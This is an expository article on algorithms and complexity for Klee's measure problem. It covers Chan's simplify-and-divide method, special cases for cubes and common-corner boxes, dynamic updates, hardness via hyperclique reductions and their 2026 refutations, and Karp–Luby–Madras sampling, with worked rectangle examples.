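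If a rectangle partly covers a cell but has no corner inside it, the rectangle ends inside the cell in only one direction and spans it in the other, because ending in both directions would put a corner there. A slab is a box that ends inside a cell in one direction and spans the cell in all the others.

Suppose a cell has width w and height h, its vertical slabs cover a length a of the width, and its horizontal slabs cover a length b of the height. The uncovered area is (w − a)(h − b), so the slabs cover wh − (w − a)(h − b). In the cell [2, 6]×[0, 4], for example, B is a horizontal slab covering half the height and C is a vertical slab covering half the width. They leave 2 × 2 = 4 of the cell's area of 16 uncovered, so they cover 12, which agrees with 8 + 8 − 4 from inclusion–exclusion. Two segment trees per cell keep a and b up to date.

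When the sweep inserts or deletes a rectangle, it updates only O(√n) cells individually. The rectangle's vertical edges lie in at most two columns, where they cross O(√n) cells, and its horizontal edges pass through at most two cells in each of the √n columns. The cells it covers completely form an unbroken run in each column, and an additional segment tree per column can update the whole run at once. Each insertion or deletion therefore takes O(√n log n) steps, and all 2n of them take O(n^(3/2) log n).

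Chan's *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* describes a form of the partition that also works in higher dimensions. The sweep handles one dimension, and the remaining d − 1 dimensions need O(n^((d−1)/2)) cells, each meeting the sides of O(√n) boxes. Multiplying these two bounds and including the log n factor from the segment trees gives a running time of O(n^(d/2) log n).

### Chan's method: simplify, then divide

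The Overmars–Yap bound stood for about twenty years. The first improvement, Timothy Chan's *A (slightly) faster algorithm for Klee's measure problem*, replaced the factor log n by 2^(O(log* n)), where log* n is the number of times one must take logarithms to get from n to 1 or less. This number grows very slowly and is only 4 for n = 10,000. In 2013 Chan removed the remaining factor with a much simpler algorithm that uses neither a sweep nor a segment tree.

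The algorithm finds the uncovered volume inside a large box that contains all the others, and subtracting this from the large box's volume gives the union. The large box is the first cell, and the algorithm treats each cell as follows:

1. If only a few boxes meet the cell, compute the uncovered volume directly.
2. Otherwise, simplify by removing every slab and closing up the space it filled.
3. Cut the cell in two, and repeat the procedure in each half with the boxes that meet it.

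In step 2, the slabs that end along a given axis behave like intervals on that axis, and Klee's scan finds the stretches they cover. The algorithm deletes these stretches, closes the gaps and shifts the ends of the other boxes to match. Everything deleted was covered, so the uncovered volume is unchanged.

The three rectangles need only one cut. The starting cell, [0, 6]×[0, 4], has area 24. C spans its full height, so it is a slab, covering 3 to 5 on the first axis. Deleting the slab leaves the cell [0, 4]×[0, 4], in which A becomes [0, 3]×[0, 2] and B becomes [2, 4]×[1, 3]. Three corners remain inside the cell: A's at (3, 2) and B's at (2, 1) and (2, 3). The median of their first coordinates is 2, so the cut goes at 2 on the first axis.

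In the left half, [0, 2]×[0, 4], A is a slab covering half the height and B is absent, so the uncovered area is 2 × 2 = 4. In the right half, [2, 4]×[0, 4], B is a slab covering heights 1 to 3. Deleting those heights and closing the gap leaves a 2 × 2 square in which A fills a unit square, so the uncovered area is 3. The total uncovered area is 7, and the union has area 16 − 7 = 9.

To bound the running time, Chan counts the boxes' faces of dimension d − 2, where a box ends in two directions. These are corners in the plane and edges in three dimensions. A box that survives the simplification ends inside the cell in at least two directions, so at least one of these faces passes through the cell. The number of surviving boxes is therefore at most the number of such faces in the cell, and the cuts need to reduce that number quickly.

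Take three dimensions and cut once along each axis, at the median each time. This makes eight cells. An edge has a fixed position on two of the axes, and the cuts along those two axes each halve the number of such edges in a cell. Each of the eight cells therefore has about a quarter of the edges, and T(n), the time for n edges, satisfies

T(n) = 8T(n/4) + O(n).

The solution is O(n^(3/2)), because 8 = 4^(3/2). Without the simplification, the algorithm would have to keep cutting until the slabs were gone too. A side of a box has a fixed position on only one axis, so each of the eight cells would contain half of the sides. The recurrence would then be T(n) = 8T(n/2) + O(n), which solves to O(n³), no better than the grid.

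For the exact argument in d dimensions, the benefit has to be the same at every cut, and Chan achieves this with weights. A face with fixed positions on axes i and j has weight 2^((i+j)/d), which is between 1 and 4. The algorithm always cuts across the first axis, at the weighted median of the faces with a fixed position on it. It then renumbers the axes, so that the first becomes the last and each of the others moves up one place. There are two kinds of face to check:

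- If a face has no fixed position on the first axis, it may run through both halves. But both of its axis numbers drop by 1, so its weight falls by a factor of 2^(2/d).
- If a face has fixed positions on the first axis and on axis j, its axis numbers change from 1 and j to d and j − 1, so its weight rises by a factor of 2^((d−2)/d). However, each half keeps at most half the weight of these faces, so their total in either half still falls by a factor of 2/2^((d−2)/d) = 2^(2/d).

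Writing n for the total weight, we get

T(n) = 2T(n/2^(2/d)) + O(n).

The last term covers the simplification and the cut, which take linear time if the algorithm sorts all the ends once at the start. After k rounds of cutting there are 2^k cells, each with weight n/2^(2k/d). The weight reaches a constant when k = (d/2) log₂ n, at which point there are n^(d/2) cells. The work in round k is proportional to the number of cells times the weight of each, or n·2^(k(1−2/d)). For d ≥ 3 this grows geometrically, so the last round dominates and the total is O(n^(d/2)). For d = 2 the exponent is zero, so each of the log₂ n rounds takes O(n) time and the total is O(n log n), the same as for Bentley's sweep. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two cases as O(n^(d/2) + n log n).

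The algorithm uses memory linear in n because it can finish one half before starting the other. Chan also adapts the method to find the largest number of boxes that cover any one point. This version records how many slabs cover each position on each axis instead of deleting the slabs. If the coordinates are integers and d is at least 5, looking up small subproblems in a table saves some logarithmic factors in the volume computation, but the exponent stays at d/2.

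### Ten thousand boxes

For n = 10,000, each extra dimension multiplies n^(d/2) by √n = 100. The times below assume a billion steps per second and ignore the constant factor.

| Dimension d | Steps, n^(d/2) | Time | Steps for a sweep, n^(d−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years | 10³⁶ |

For 10,000 boxes, inclusion–exclusion would need 2^10,000 − 1 terms in any dimension. Chan's algorithm removes the exponential dependence on the number of boxes, and so most of the difficulty caused by overlap. Its running time is still exponential in the dimension, which for a violating set is the number of inputs to the network. The algorithm can easily handle a network with two or three inputs if the network's failures form boxes, but with 10,000 boxes, ten inputs are already too many.

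### Cubes and boxes with a common corner

Some restricted families of boxes allow a smaller exponent. In the hypervolume problem, mentioned earlier in connection with Bayesian optimisation, all the boxes share a corner. Other well-studied cases are cubes of different sizes and cubes of equal size. *Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem* (Bringmann, 2013) shows how an algorithm for one case can solve another.

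Equal cubes are at least as hard as boxes with a common corner. Put the common corner at the origin, with all the boxes on the positive side of every axis, and let Δ be the longest side length. Now extend each box in the negative directions until it is a cube of side Δ. The original union is the part of the new union U that lies inside the cube Q = [0, Δ]^d, so its volume is

vol(U) + Δ^d − vol(U ∪ Q).

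An algorithm for equal cubes can also be used to compute the volume of a union of n cubes of different sizes. The method finds the volume that only the smallest cube covers, removes that cube, and repeats with the rest, adding up the volumes it finds. Each of these volumes takes two runs of the equal-cube algorithm, so the total time grows by a factor of order n.

Bringmann also reduces the general problem to the hypervolume problem, but the reduction doubles the dimension. It bends each axis into a staircase. For example, the ends of the intervals [0, 2] and [1, 3] divide the line into three unit pieces, which are represented by three unit squares going up and to the left: [2, 3]×[0, 1], [1, 2]×[1, 2] and [0, 1]×[2, 3]. The rectangle [0, 3]×[0, 2] contains the first two squares and avoids the interior of the third, just as the interval [0, 2] contains the first two pieces. The rectangle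 [0, 2]×[0, 3] does the same for [1, 3]. Both rectangles have a corner at the origin, and the area of the staircase they cover, 3, equals the length of the union of the intervals. Doing this on every axis turns n arbitrary boxes in d dimensions into a hypervolume problem with O(n) boxes in 2d dimensions, plus some extra runs to subtract the space below the staircases. A much faster hypervolume algorithm would therefore speed up the general problem.

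The first large improvement for cubes came in 2010 with Bringmann's *Klee's Measure Problem on Fat Boxes in Time O(n^((d+2)/3))*, which covers all boxes whose side lengths differ by at most a constant factor. Chan's 2013 paper lowers the exponent to (d + 1)/3 for cubes, and to d/3 for equal cubes and boxes with a common corner in four or more dimensions, all up to logarithmic factors.

The faster algorithms simplify more before they cut. Suppose all the boxes have a common corner, and consider those that end inside a cell in exactly two directions, say along axes i and j. In these two coordinates each box looks like a quadrant of the plane, and the boundary of a union of quadrants is a staircase. A monotone step function f can describe this staircase, so the uncovered region satisfies conditions such as x_j ≥ f(x_i). Chan shows that functions built from such conditions keep the same form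 after integrating over one coordinate. The algorithms can therefore replace these boxes with a number of boxes proportional to the number that end in three or more directions.

The algorithm then only has to count faces where a box ends in three directions at once. A cut reduces their total weight by a factor of 2^(3/d) instead of 2^(2/d), which changes the exponent from d/2 to d/3. Each simplification splits the problem into several, so the algorithm simplifies only after many cuts, which adds the logarithmic factors. The same method works for equal cubes. On a grid with cells the size of the cubes, each cube meets a constant number of cells and has a single corner in each, so within a cell it looks like a box extending from one of the cell's corners. Cubes of different sizes are harder because a small cube can have both ends along an axis inside one cell. Extra cuts along the cell's longest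 side handle this but add 1/3 to the exponent.

In three dimensions, near-linear algorithms exist for all of these cases, including one for cubes by Pankaj Agarwal that runs in O(n log⁴ n). With 10,000 boxes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the step counts are:

| Dimension d | General boxes | Cubes | Common corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁶ |
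| 10 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ |

At a billion steps per second, the running time in the last row falls from 3,200 years to about five days for cubes and six hours for boxes with a common corner. The two shorter times leave out logarithmic factors, which could increase them considerably.

### Inputs that are easier than the worst case

A list of general boxes may also take less time to measure than n^(d/2) suggests. Barbay, Pérez-Lantero and Rojas-Ledesma (2015), in *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions*, give three algorithms whose running times depend on how complicated the input is.

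The most useful measure is probably the profile k. For each axis, find the largest number of boxes that a single hyperplane perpendicular to that axis can cross, and let k be the smallest of these numbers. If the boxes lie spread out along even one axis, k is small. The algorithm cuts space across that axis after every 2k box ends, which gives O(n/k) pieces that each meet O(k) boxes. Chan's algorithm takes O(k^(d/2)) steps on each piece, so the total is

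O(n log n + n·k^((d−2)/2)).

With 10,000 boxes in five dimensions and k = 100, the second term is 10⁷ instead of 10¹⁰. In ten dimensions it is 10¹² instead of 10²⁰, which reduces the running time from thousands of years to about a quarter of an hour. Chan's algorithm gets some of this benefit without the extra cuts, but only if the boxes are spread out along every axis.

Discarding every box that lies inside another can also save time. If h boxes remain, Barbay and colleagues obtain a running time of O(n (log h)^(2d−2) + h^(d/2)). The logarithmic factor can be large. For 10,000 boxes in five dimensions with h = 100, the first term is about 4 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2, while comparing every pair of boxes would take about 10⁸ comparisons.

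The third measure depends on the graph that has a node for each box and an edge between every two boxes that intersect. If this graph is a tree, some box splits it into two parts of at most half the size, and no box in one part intersects any box in the other. The volume of the union is the sum of the volumes of the two parts, each taken together with the splitting box, minus the volume of the splitting box, which the sum counts twice. Repeating this on each part takes O(n log n) time in any fixed dimension. The row of four overlapping strips in the last section gives a tree, since each strip overlaps only its neighbours.

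For other graphs, the algorithm splits at a small group of boxes instead of a single one. The size of the groups depends on the graph's treewidth ω, which is 1 for a tree and n − 1 if all n boxes intersect each other. If the algorithm is given a suitable way to divide the graph, it runs in O(n log n + n·ω^(d/2)) time. If it has only the boxes, it must also find the division, and its running time then has a term of n⁴ω log ω. This version can't be faster than Chan's O(n^(d/2)) algorithm unless d is greater than 8.

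### Exact algorithms in 2026

Rerunning the whole algorithm every time a box is added or removed is wasteful. Bhore, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dynamic Data Structures for Maximum Depth and Klee's Measure of Boxes*, keep the exact volume up to date in about n^((d−1)/2) steps per insertion or deletion, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is an average over a long sequence of changes, so a single change may take more steps. Starting again would take √n times as many steps, so with 10,000 boxes in three dimensions, an update takes on the order of 10,000 steps instead of a million.

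In the plane, the method divides the rectangles' range into √n columns with O(√n) corners each. A rectangle spans every column it meets, except for the one or two that contain its corners. In the columns it spans, it acts as an interval, which takes a logarithmic number of steps to insert or delete. In the one or two columns that contain its corners, the method recomputes the contribution of the O(√n) rectangles with corners there. Inserting or deleting a rectangle takes about √n steps in total.

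In higher dimensions, the same plan is too slow if it cuts each cell at every end of every box, because this produces too many pieces. Bhore and colleagues avoid some of these cuts by choosing an order for the axes. For each box that only partly covers a cell, they make no cut along the first axis on which the box ends inside the cell. Cuts along the later axes are enough to make the box a slab in every piece. Some orders produce far fewer pieces than others, so the data structure keeps counts for every order and uses the best order for each cell.

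This result doesn't give a faster algorithm for a fixed list of boxes. A sweep over n boxes in d + 1 dimensions makes 2n updates to a d-dimensional collection, each taking about n^((d−1)/2) time. The total is about n·n^((d−1)/2) = n^((d+1)/2), which matches Chan's bound for d + 1 dimensions except for extra logarithmic factors.

At the end of November 2026, the best known running time for general boxes was still n^(d/2). That month, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, and Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted a conjecture that would have ruled out any substantial improvement on n^(3/2) in three dimensions. Fischer notes that faster algorithms are now a realistic hope for many of the affected problems, including Klee's measure problem, but neither paper gives a faster algorithm for boxes.

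## How hard exact computation is

If the dimension grows with the input, no algorithm can compute the exact volume of a union of boxes in polynomial time unless P = NP. Overlap between the boxes is enough to make the problem this hard. The evidence for hardness is much weaker when the dimension is fixed, and some of it depended on a conjecture that was refuted in November 2026.

### Counting assignments with boxes

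Bringmann and Friedrich prove that Klee's measure problem is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. They start from the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a monotone formula, which is an AND of clauses that are each an OR of variables without negations. This counting problem is #P-hard, even though finding one satisfying assignment is trivial because setting every variable to true works.

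Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). Give each variable an axis from 0 to 2, on which [0, 1] stands for false and [1, 2] for true. The cube [0, 2]³ then consists of eight unit cubes, one per assignment. A clause fails when all its variables are false, and the assignments where this happens fill a box:

- x₁ or x₂ fails in [0, 1]×[0, 1]×[0, 2], with volume 2
- x₂ or x₃ fails in [0, 2]×[0, 1]×[0, 1], with volume 2

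The boxes overlap in the unit cube where all three variables are false, so their union has volume 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Three of the eight assignments therefore fail, and the other five satisfy the formula.

In the same way, a formula with d variables and n clauses gives n boxes in d dimensions, and the number of satisfying assignments is 2^d minus the volume of their union. Writing down the boxes takes about nd steps, so an algorithm that measured the union in time polynomial in n and d would let us count the assignments in polynomial time. All the boxes have a corner at the origin, so the hypervolume problem is #P-hard too.

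Each of these boxes is easy to measure, and there are only as many boxes as clauses, so the hardness comes entirely from overlap. Dyer and Frieze's theorem about a cube cut by a half-space shows that measuring a single polytope is hard even without overlap. Computing the exact volume of a union of polytopes is hard both because the polytopes overlap and because each one can be hard to measure.

### The volume that the boxes leave uncovered

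#P-hardness concerns exact answers. Random sampling can approximate the volume of a union of boxes to any relative error in polynomial time, as the next section explains. The volume outside the boxes, which is 5 in the example, is a different matter. Bringmann and Friedrich prove that for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of 2^(d^(1−ε)) unless NP = BPP. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few computer scientists expect it to contain all of NP. The theorem is about intersections of sets. Here each set is what remains of the large cube after taking away one box, and the uncovered region is the intersection of these sets.

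A weaker result is easy to show for boxes in arbitrary positions. If a clause contains negated variables, its box runs from 1 to 2 on the axes of those variables instead of from 0 to 1. The uncovered volume is positive exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so approximating this volume within any factor would solve an NP-complete problem. This argument fails when all the boxes share the corner at the origin, because they never cover the cube [1, 2]^d.

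Counting can still be hard to approximate in that case, as an example with graphs shows. A graph with N vertices can be turned into a formula with one variable for each vertex and a clause (x_u or x_v) for each edge. The vertices whose variables are false in a satisfying assignment then form an independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them.

Suppose we replace each vertex with t copies, and join every copy of u to every copy of v whenever the graph has an edge between u and v. An independent set of s vertices in the original graph then accounts for (2^t − 1)^s assignments, one for each way of choosing at least one copy of each vertex. Each additional vertex multiplies this number by almost 2^t, while the original graph has at most 2^N independent sets, so the largest ones dominate the total if t is much larger than N. Even an estimate of the total that is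 wrong by a factor of nearly 2^(t/2) is enough to determine their size, which is NP-hard to find. If t = N^c, the number of variables is d = N^(c+1), so t = d^(c/(c+1)), and the exponent approaches 1 as c grows.

Subtracting an estimate of the union from the volume of the cube doesn't get around the theorem. If the boxes leave one part in a billion uncovered, a 1% error in the union's volume is ten million times the uncovered volume. Either volume is easy to estimate to within an additive error, and Bringmann and Friedrich give a simple algorithm for this. If the boxes contain a network's failures, sampling can therefore estimate the failing volume to a small relative error, but it may not estimate the safe volume as accurately when almost every input fails.

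### Cliques as uncovered cells

When the dimension d is fixed, n^(d/2) is polynomial in n, so #P-hardness has no bearing on the running time. The only known unconditional lower bound is of order n log n, which Fredman and Weide proved for intervals on a line. Bringmann notes that it is the best known unconditional bound in every dimension. Bentley's sweep matches it in the plane, but in three dimensions a gap remains between n log n and the upper bound of n^(3/2).

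Researchers have tried to explain that gap with conditional lower bounds. These show that a faster algorithm for boxes would give a surprisingly fast algorithm for some other problem. Chan found the first one in 2010, using k-cliques. A k-clique is a set of k vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them.

To look for a triangle (a 3-clique) in a graph, number its N vertices from 0 to N − 1 and take the cube [0, N]³. The unit cube whose lowest corner is (u, v, w) represents the choice of vertices u, v and w. For every u and v with no edge between them, including u = v, add the box [u, u + 1] × [v, v + 1] × [0, N], which covers every choice with u first and v second. Do the same for the other two pairs of axes. A unit cube is then left uncovered exactly when its three vertices form a triangle.

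For example, take a graph with four vertices and edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 and 2–3. Eight of the 16 ordered pairs of vertices have no edge, so there are 24 boxes, eight for each of the three pairs of axes. The large cube has volume 64, and the boxes leave six unit cubes uncovered, one for each order of the vertices 0, 1 and 2. The union therefore has volume 58, whereas it would have volume 64 if the graph had no triangle.

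For d-cliques, the same construction uses d dimensions and n boxes, where n is on the order of N² for fixed d. A running time of n^(d/2) therefore corresponds to N^d, the time it takes to check every choice of d vertices. A box-union algorithm with an exponent below d/2 would find d-cliques faster than exhaustive search.

However, fast matrix multiplication already does this. It multiplies two N×N matrices in about N^ω steps for some ω below 3, and finding triangles takes the same time. When Künnemann considered the problem in 2022, the best bound on ω was about 2.373. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2.25. With that bound, the reduction shows only that boxes in three dimensions need about n^1.125 steps, even if no faster method for triangles exists.

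Chan therefore limits the conclusion to "purely combinatorial" algorithms, which avoid fast matrix multiplication. Given current knowledge, we can't expect such an algorithm to improve on n^(d/2) by more than logarithmic factors. Künnemann objects that "purely combinatorial" has no generally accepted definition and that matrix multiplication is reasonable to try.

### Several vertices on one axis

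Künnemann replaced graphs with 3-uniform hypergraphs, where each edge joins three vertices instead of two. A k-hyperclique is a set of k vertices in which every three form an edge. In 2018 Andrea Lincoln, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proposed the Hyperclique Hypothesis, under which finding a k-hyperclique in these hypergraphs takes essentially N^k steps for every k ≥ 4. Matrix multiplication didn't seem to speed up the search, so a reduction from this problem could give a lower bound for all algorithms.

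The direct version of Chan's construction is too weak. Ruling out a missing edge now requires fixing three vertices, so there can be N³ boxes. In three dimensions there are also only N³ choices to check, so the lower bound is just n.

Künnemann's solution was to put more than one vertex on each axis. For four vertices, v₁, v₂, v₃ and w, each axis is N² long, and position v_i·N + w on axis i stands for the pair (v_i, w). All positions with the same v_i lie next to each other, like the three-digit numbers that begin with 37, so a single interval can contain them. The positions with the same w are spread along the axis, N apart.

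The vertex w appears on all three axes, so extra boxes have to cover the cells where its values disagree. For each choice of v₁ and w on the first axis and v₂ on the second, the positions on the second axis with that v₂ and a smaller w form one interval, and those with a larger w form another. Two boxes are therefore enough for each choice of three vertices, which makes 2N³ boxes for this pair of axes. Covering the missing edges also takes on the order of N³ boxes. Since n is on the order of N³ and the boxes encode N⁴ choices, the lower bound rises to n^(4/3).

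To reach n^(3/2), Künnemann divides 3g vertices into three groups of g. Each axis lists one group in order, then the next in reverse, so every group appears on two axes. To rule out a missing edge, a box has to fix all the vertices listed before those in the edge. The opposite orders allow several ways to do this, and the one that fixes the fewest vertices fixes at most 2g − 2 besides the three in the edge. The construction therefore uses about N^(2g+1) boxes for N^(3g) choices, which gives an exponent of 3g/(2g + 1). The exponent is 1.43 for g = 10 and 1.49 for g = 100, and it approaches 3/2 as g grows.

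Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023), in *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, turned the search for good orderings into a combinatorial problem of its own. They need d lists of K vertices, one list per axis, in which the first few entries of up to three lists together include any three chosen vertices. If these beginnings never need more than α entries in total, and the repeated vertices don't come too late in the lists, the lower bound is n^(K/α). A computer search found lists with K = 40 and α = 21 for four dimensions, which gives 40/21, or about 1.90476. For five dimensions it found K = 40 and α = 18. The exponents compare as follows:

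| Dimension d | Best algorithm | Künnemann's bound | Gorbachev and Künnemann's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.778 | 1.905 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.083 | 2.222 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.571 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.704 | 4.054 |

Gorbachev and Künnemann also proved that lists of this kind can't give an exponent arbitrarily close to 2 in four dimensions. In high dimensions, the exponent they give can exceed d/3 by at most a term of order √d, so the method can't reach d/2 there.

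If the hypothesis had been true, these bounds would also have shown that general boxes are harder than cubes, because cubes in four dimensions take about n^1.667 steps, fewer than either bound for general boxes.

### The Hyperclique Hypothesis fails

The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis in November 2026 are algebraic. To count 4-hypercliques, one can add up the products

A(x, y, z)·B(x, y, w)·C(x, z, w)·D(y, z, w)

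over all choices of four vertices, where each factor is 1 if its three vertices form an edge and 0 otherwise. Earlier work had shown that a large class of algebraic methods can't beat N⁴ steps if they always combine the four tables in the same order. Fischer avoids this barrier by repeatedly splitting the sum into smaller sums with plus and minus signs. For each part, the algorithm pairs A with B and C with D, or B with C and D with A, whichever is cheaper, and uses matrix multiplication to do the work. This takes about N^3.99999 steps. Chan and colleagues reduced the exponent to 3.957 by a different method. Alman and colleagues also refuted the hypothesis independently.

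The savings extend to larger hypercliques, so the bounds in the table no longer rule out faster algorithms. Künnemann had pointed out that his argument needed only a weaker assumption, that counting hypercliques is hard even if finding one isn't. That assumption is false too, because the new algorithms count hypercliques as well as find them.

The reduction doesn't give a faster algorithm for boxes, because it only turns hypergraphs into collections of boxes. It shows that a fast algorithm for boxes would find hypercliques quickly. We could use a fast hyperclique algorithm to measure boxes only if we could also turn an arbitrary collection of boxes into hypergraphs, and nobody has shown how to do that efficiently.

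Researchers already knew how to turn Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula with three variables per clause, into a search for hypercliques. Chan and colleagues used this reduction to obtain an algorithm that takes about 2^(0.99m) steps for m variables. Earlier methods had saved much less over trying all 2^m assignments.

Künnemann's reduction is still correct. Combined with the exponent 3.957, it shows that an algorithm for three-dimensional boxes that runs in less than about n^1.484 time would also improve on the hyperclique algorithm of Chan and colleagues. But that algorithm dates from November 2026, and there is no particular reason to think it is the best possible.

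The related weighted depth problem has also lost its lower bound. In this problem, each box has a weight, and the task is to find a point that maximizes the total weight of the boxes containing it. The lower bound of n^(d/2) depended on the assumption that finding cliques in graphs with weighted edges is hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted that assumption in October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

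All of these refutations use fast matrix multiplication, so Chan's barrier for purely combinatorial algorithms still holds. A faster algorithm for boxes would probably have to use fast matrix multiplication too.

### What the clique reduction still supports

Chan's reduction from ordinary graphs also implies that, if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can measure the union of n boxes in d dimensions in f(d)·n^c steps, where f is any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. The reduction produces on the order of N² boxes in k dimensions, so such an algorithm would find k-cliques in about f(k)·N^(2c) steps, with a slightly different f. The assumption FPT ≠ W[1], which is parameterised complexity's counterpart to P ≠ NP, is equivalent to there being no such clique algorithm.

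The developments of 2026 do not change this conclusion. If FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent of n has to grow with the dimension, so even a running time like 2^(2^d)·n³ is impossible. Döring and Tennigkeit (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Mixed 2-Sided Orthant Depth*, prove that the closely related problem of finding the largest cover number is W[1]-hard in the dimension, even if each region is a simple box with just one upper and one lower bound, on two different coordinates.

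How quickly the exponent has to grow is a separate question. A running time of n^(o(d)) has an exponent that becomes a vanishing fraction of d as d grows, such as √d or d/log d. Bringmann and Friedrich state that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out such a running time, but no known argument proves this. Gorbachev and Künnemann instead rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can decide in 2^(cm) steps whether a formula with m variables and three variables per clause is satisfiable. If ETH holds, there is no N^(o(k)) algorithm for k-cliques, and so no n^(o(d)) algorithm for boxes.

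In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(m log log m/√(log m))).

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type save no time on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. ETH is still false, because it was a claim about how the time grows as the number of variables goes to infinity.

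The refutation removes the argument against an n^(o(d)) algorithm for boxes, but it provides neither such an algorithm nor an N^(o(k)) algorithm for cliques. Brunner and colleagues mention a new method for k-cliques, from November 2026, but it improves only the constant in the exponent on the graphs relevant here.

Part of the old conclusion follows from an older assumption that the new algorithms don't contradict. This assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, was proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. It states that satisfiability for formulas of length L can't be decided in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on the time needed to solve k×k Clique. In this problem, the vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row.

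Chan's construction applies directly to k×k Clique. It uses one axis for each row, with k positions on it, and a box for each pair of vertices in different rows that have no edge between them. This gives at most k⁴/2 boxes in k dimensions. If we could measure the union of n boxes in d dimensions in n^(d^(1−ε)) steps, we could solve k×k Clique in about 2^(4k^(1−ε) log₂ k) steps, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The hypothesis rules out an exponent of √d for boxes, but not d/log d, because the argument is too coarse to exclude an improvement of only a logarithmic factor.

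Assuming that k×k Clique has no 2^(o(k log k))-time algorithm rules out every n^(o(d)) algorithm. Stefan Szeider proposed this assumption as the k×k Clique Hypothesis at the end of October 2026. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* notes that it also rules out F(k)·N^(o(k)) time for k-cliques, for any computable function F. Chan's reduction then rules out f(d)·n^(o(d)) time for boxes, for any computable function f. ETH used to give the same bound, but researchers have had only a few weeks to try to refute the new hypothesis.

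Even if it turns out to be false, exact computation in high dimensions may still be impractical. An algorithm with an exponent of d/log₂ d would take about 10⁶⁰ steps for 10,000 boxes in a hundred dimensions.

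## Estimating a union by random sampling: the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm

The best exact algorithm would need thousands of years for 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions, but random sampling can estimate the volume of their union to within 1% in less than a minute. The sample points have to come from the boxes themselves, because sampling from a larger region around them can fail completely.

Sampling from a larger region takes too many draws when the union fills little of that region, just as estimating a violation rate from random inputs does when failures are rare. *DNF Counting and Unreliability* (Oveis Gharan, 2026) explains that the number of points needed grows in proportion to the ratio of the region's volume to the union's. The method works well for the three rectangles, which fill 17/24 of the smallest box around them, [0, 6]×[0, 4].

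That ratio can be enormous even for the tightest box. Suppose two cubes of side 1/10 sit in opposite corners of the ten-dimensional unit cube. The smallest box containing both is the whole unit cube, and they fill two parts in ten billion of it. Estimating their combined volume with an error of 10% would take about 5 × 10¹¹ random points, even though the cubes don't overlap and adding their volumes gives the exact answer.

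### Sampling from the sets

*A new Monte-Carlo method for estimating the failure probability* (Karp and Luby, 1983) introduced an estimator that avoids this problem. Suppose the three rectangles are cut from separate sheets of paper. The pieces have a total area of S₁ = 24, and each point of the union appears on as many pieces as its cover number. We can draw a point uniformly from the pieces by choosing a rectangle with probability proportional to its area and then drawing a uniform point inside it.

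Points that lie in more sets are more likely to be sampled. The procedure chooses a set of volume V with probability V/S₁, then picks a point uniformly from that set, with density 1/V. The factors of V cancel, so each set containing a point x adds 1/S₁ to the density at x. If x has cover number m, its density is therefore m/S₁.

Giving each point a weight of 1/m corrects for this exactly. The expected weight is the integral of (m/S₁)·(1/m) = 1/S₁ over the union, which is the union volume divided by S₁. Call this ratio ρ. Multiplying the average weight by S₁ therefore gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that its expected value is the true union volume. For the rectangles:

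| Cover number m | Area | Chance of landing there | Weight 1/m | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11/24 | 1 | 11/24 |
| 2 | 5 | 10/24 | 1/2 | 5/24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/24 | 1/3 | 1/24 |
| Total | 17 | 1 | | 17/24 |

The expected weight is 17/24, and multiplying it by 24 gives 17. (The bounding box happens to have the same area as the three sheets together, so ρ equals the fraction of the bounding box that the union fills. This is a coincidence.)

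The ratio ρ is at least 1/n, because the union contains the largest of the n sets, whose volume is at least the average, S₁/n. It equals 1/n when all the sets coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. By contrast, the union can fill an arbitrarily small fraction of a bounding region. For the two cubes in opposite corners, ρ is 1 and every point has a weight of 1, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

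### Counting every set or only the first

Finding a point's cover number takes up to n tests, where a test checks whether one set contains one point. A simpler correction doesn't need the cover number. It numbers the sets and counts a point only if the set it came from is the first that contains it. A point with cover number m is equally likely to have come from any of the m sets that contain it, so it counts with probability 1/m. The fraction of points that count therefore has the same expected value, ρ. With the rectangles in the order A, B, C, the regions that count are all of A (area 8), the part of B outside A (6), and the part of C outside both (3), for a total area of 17.

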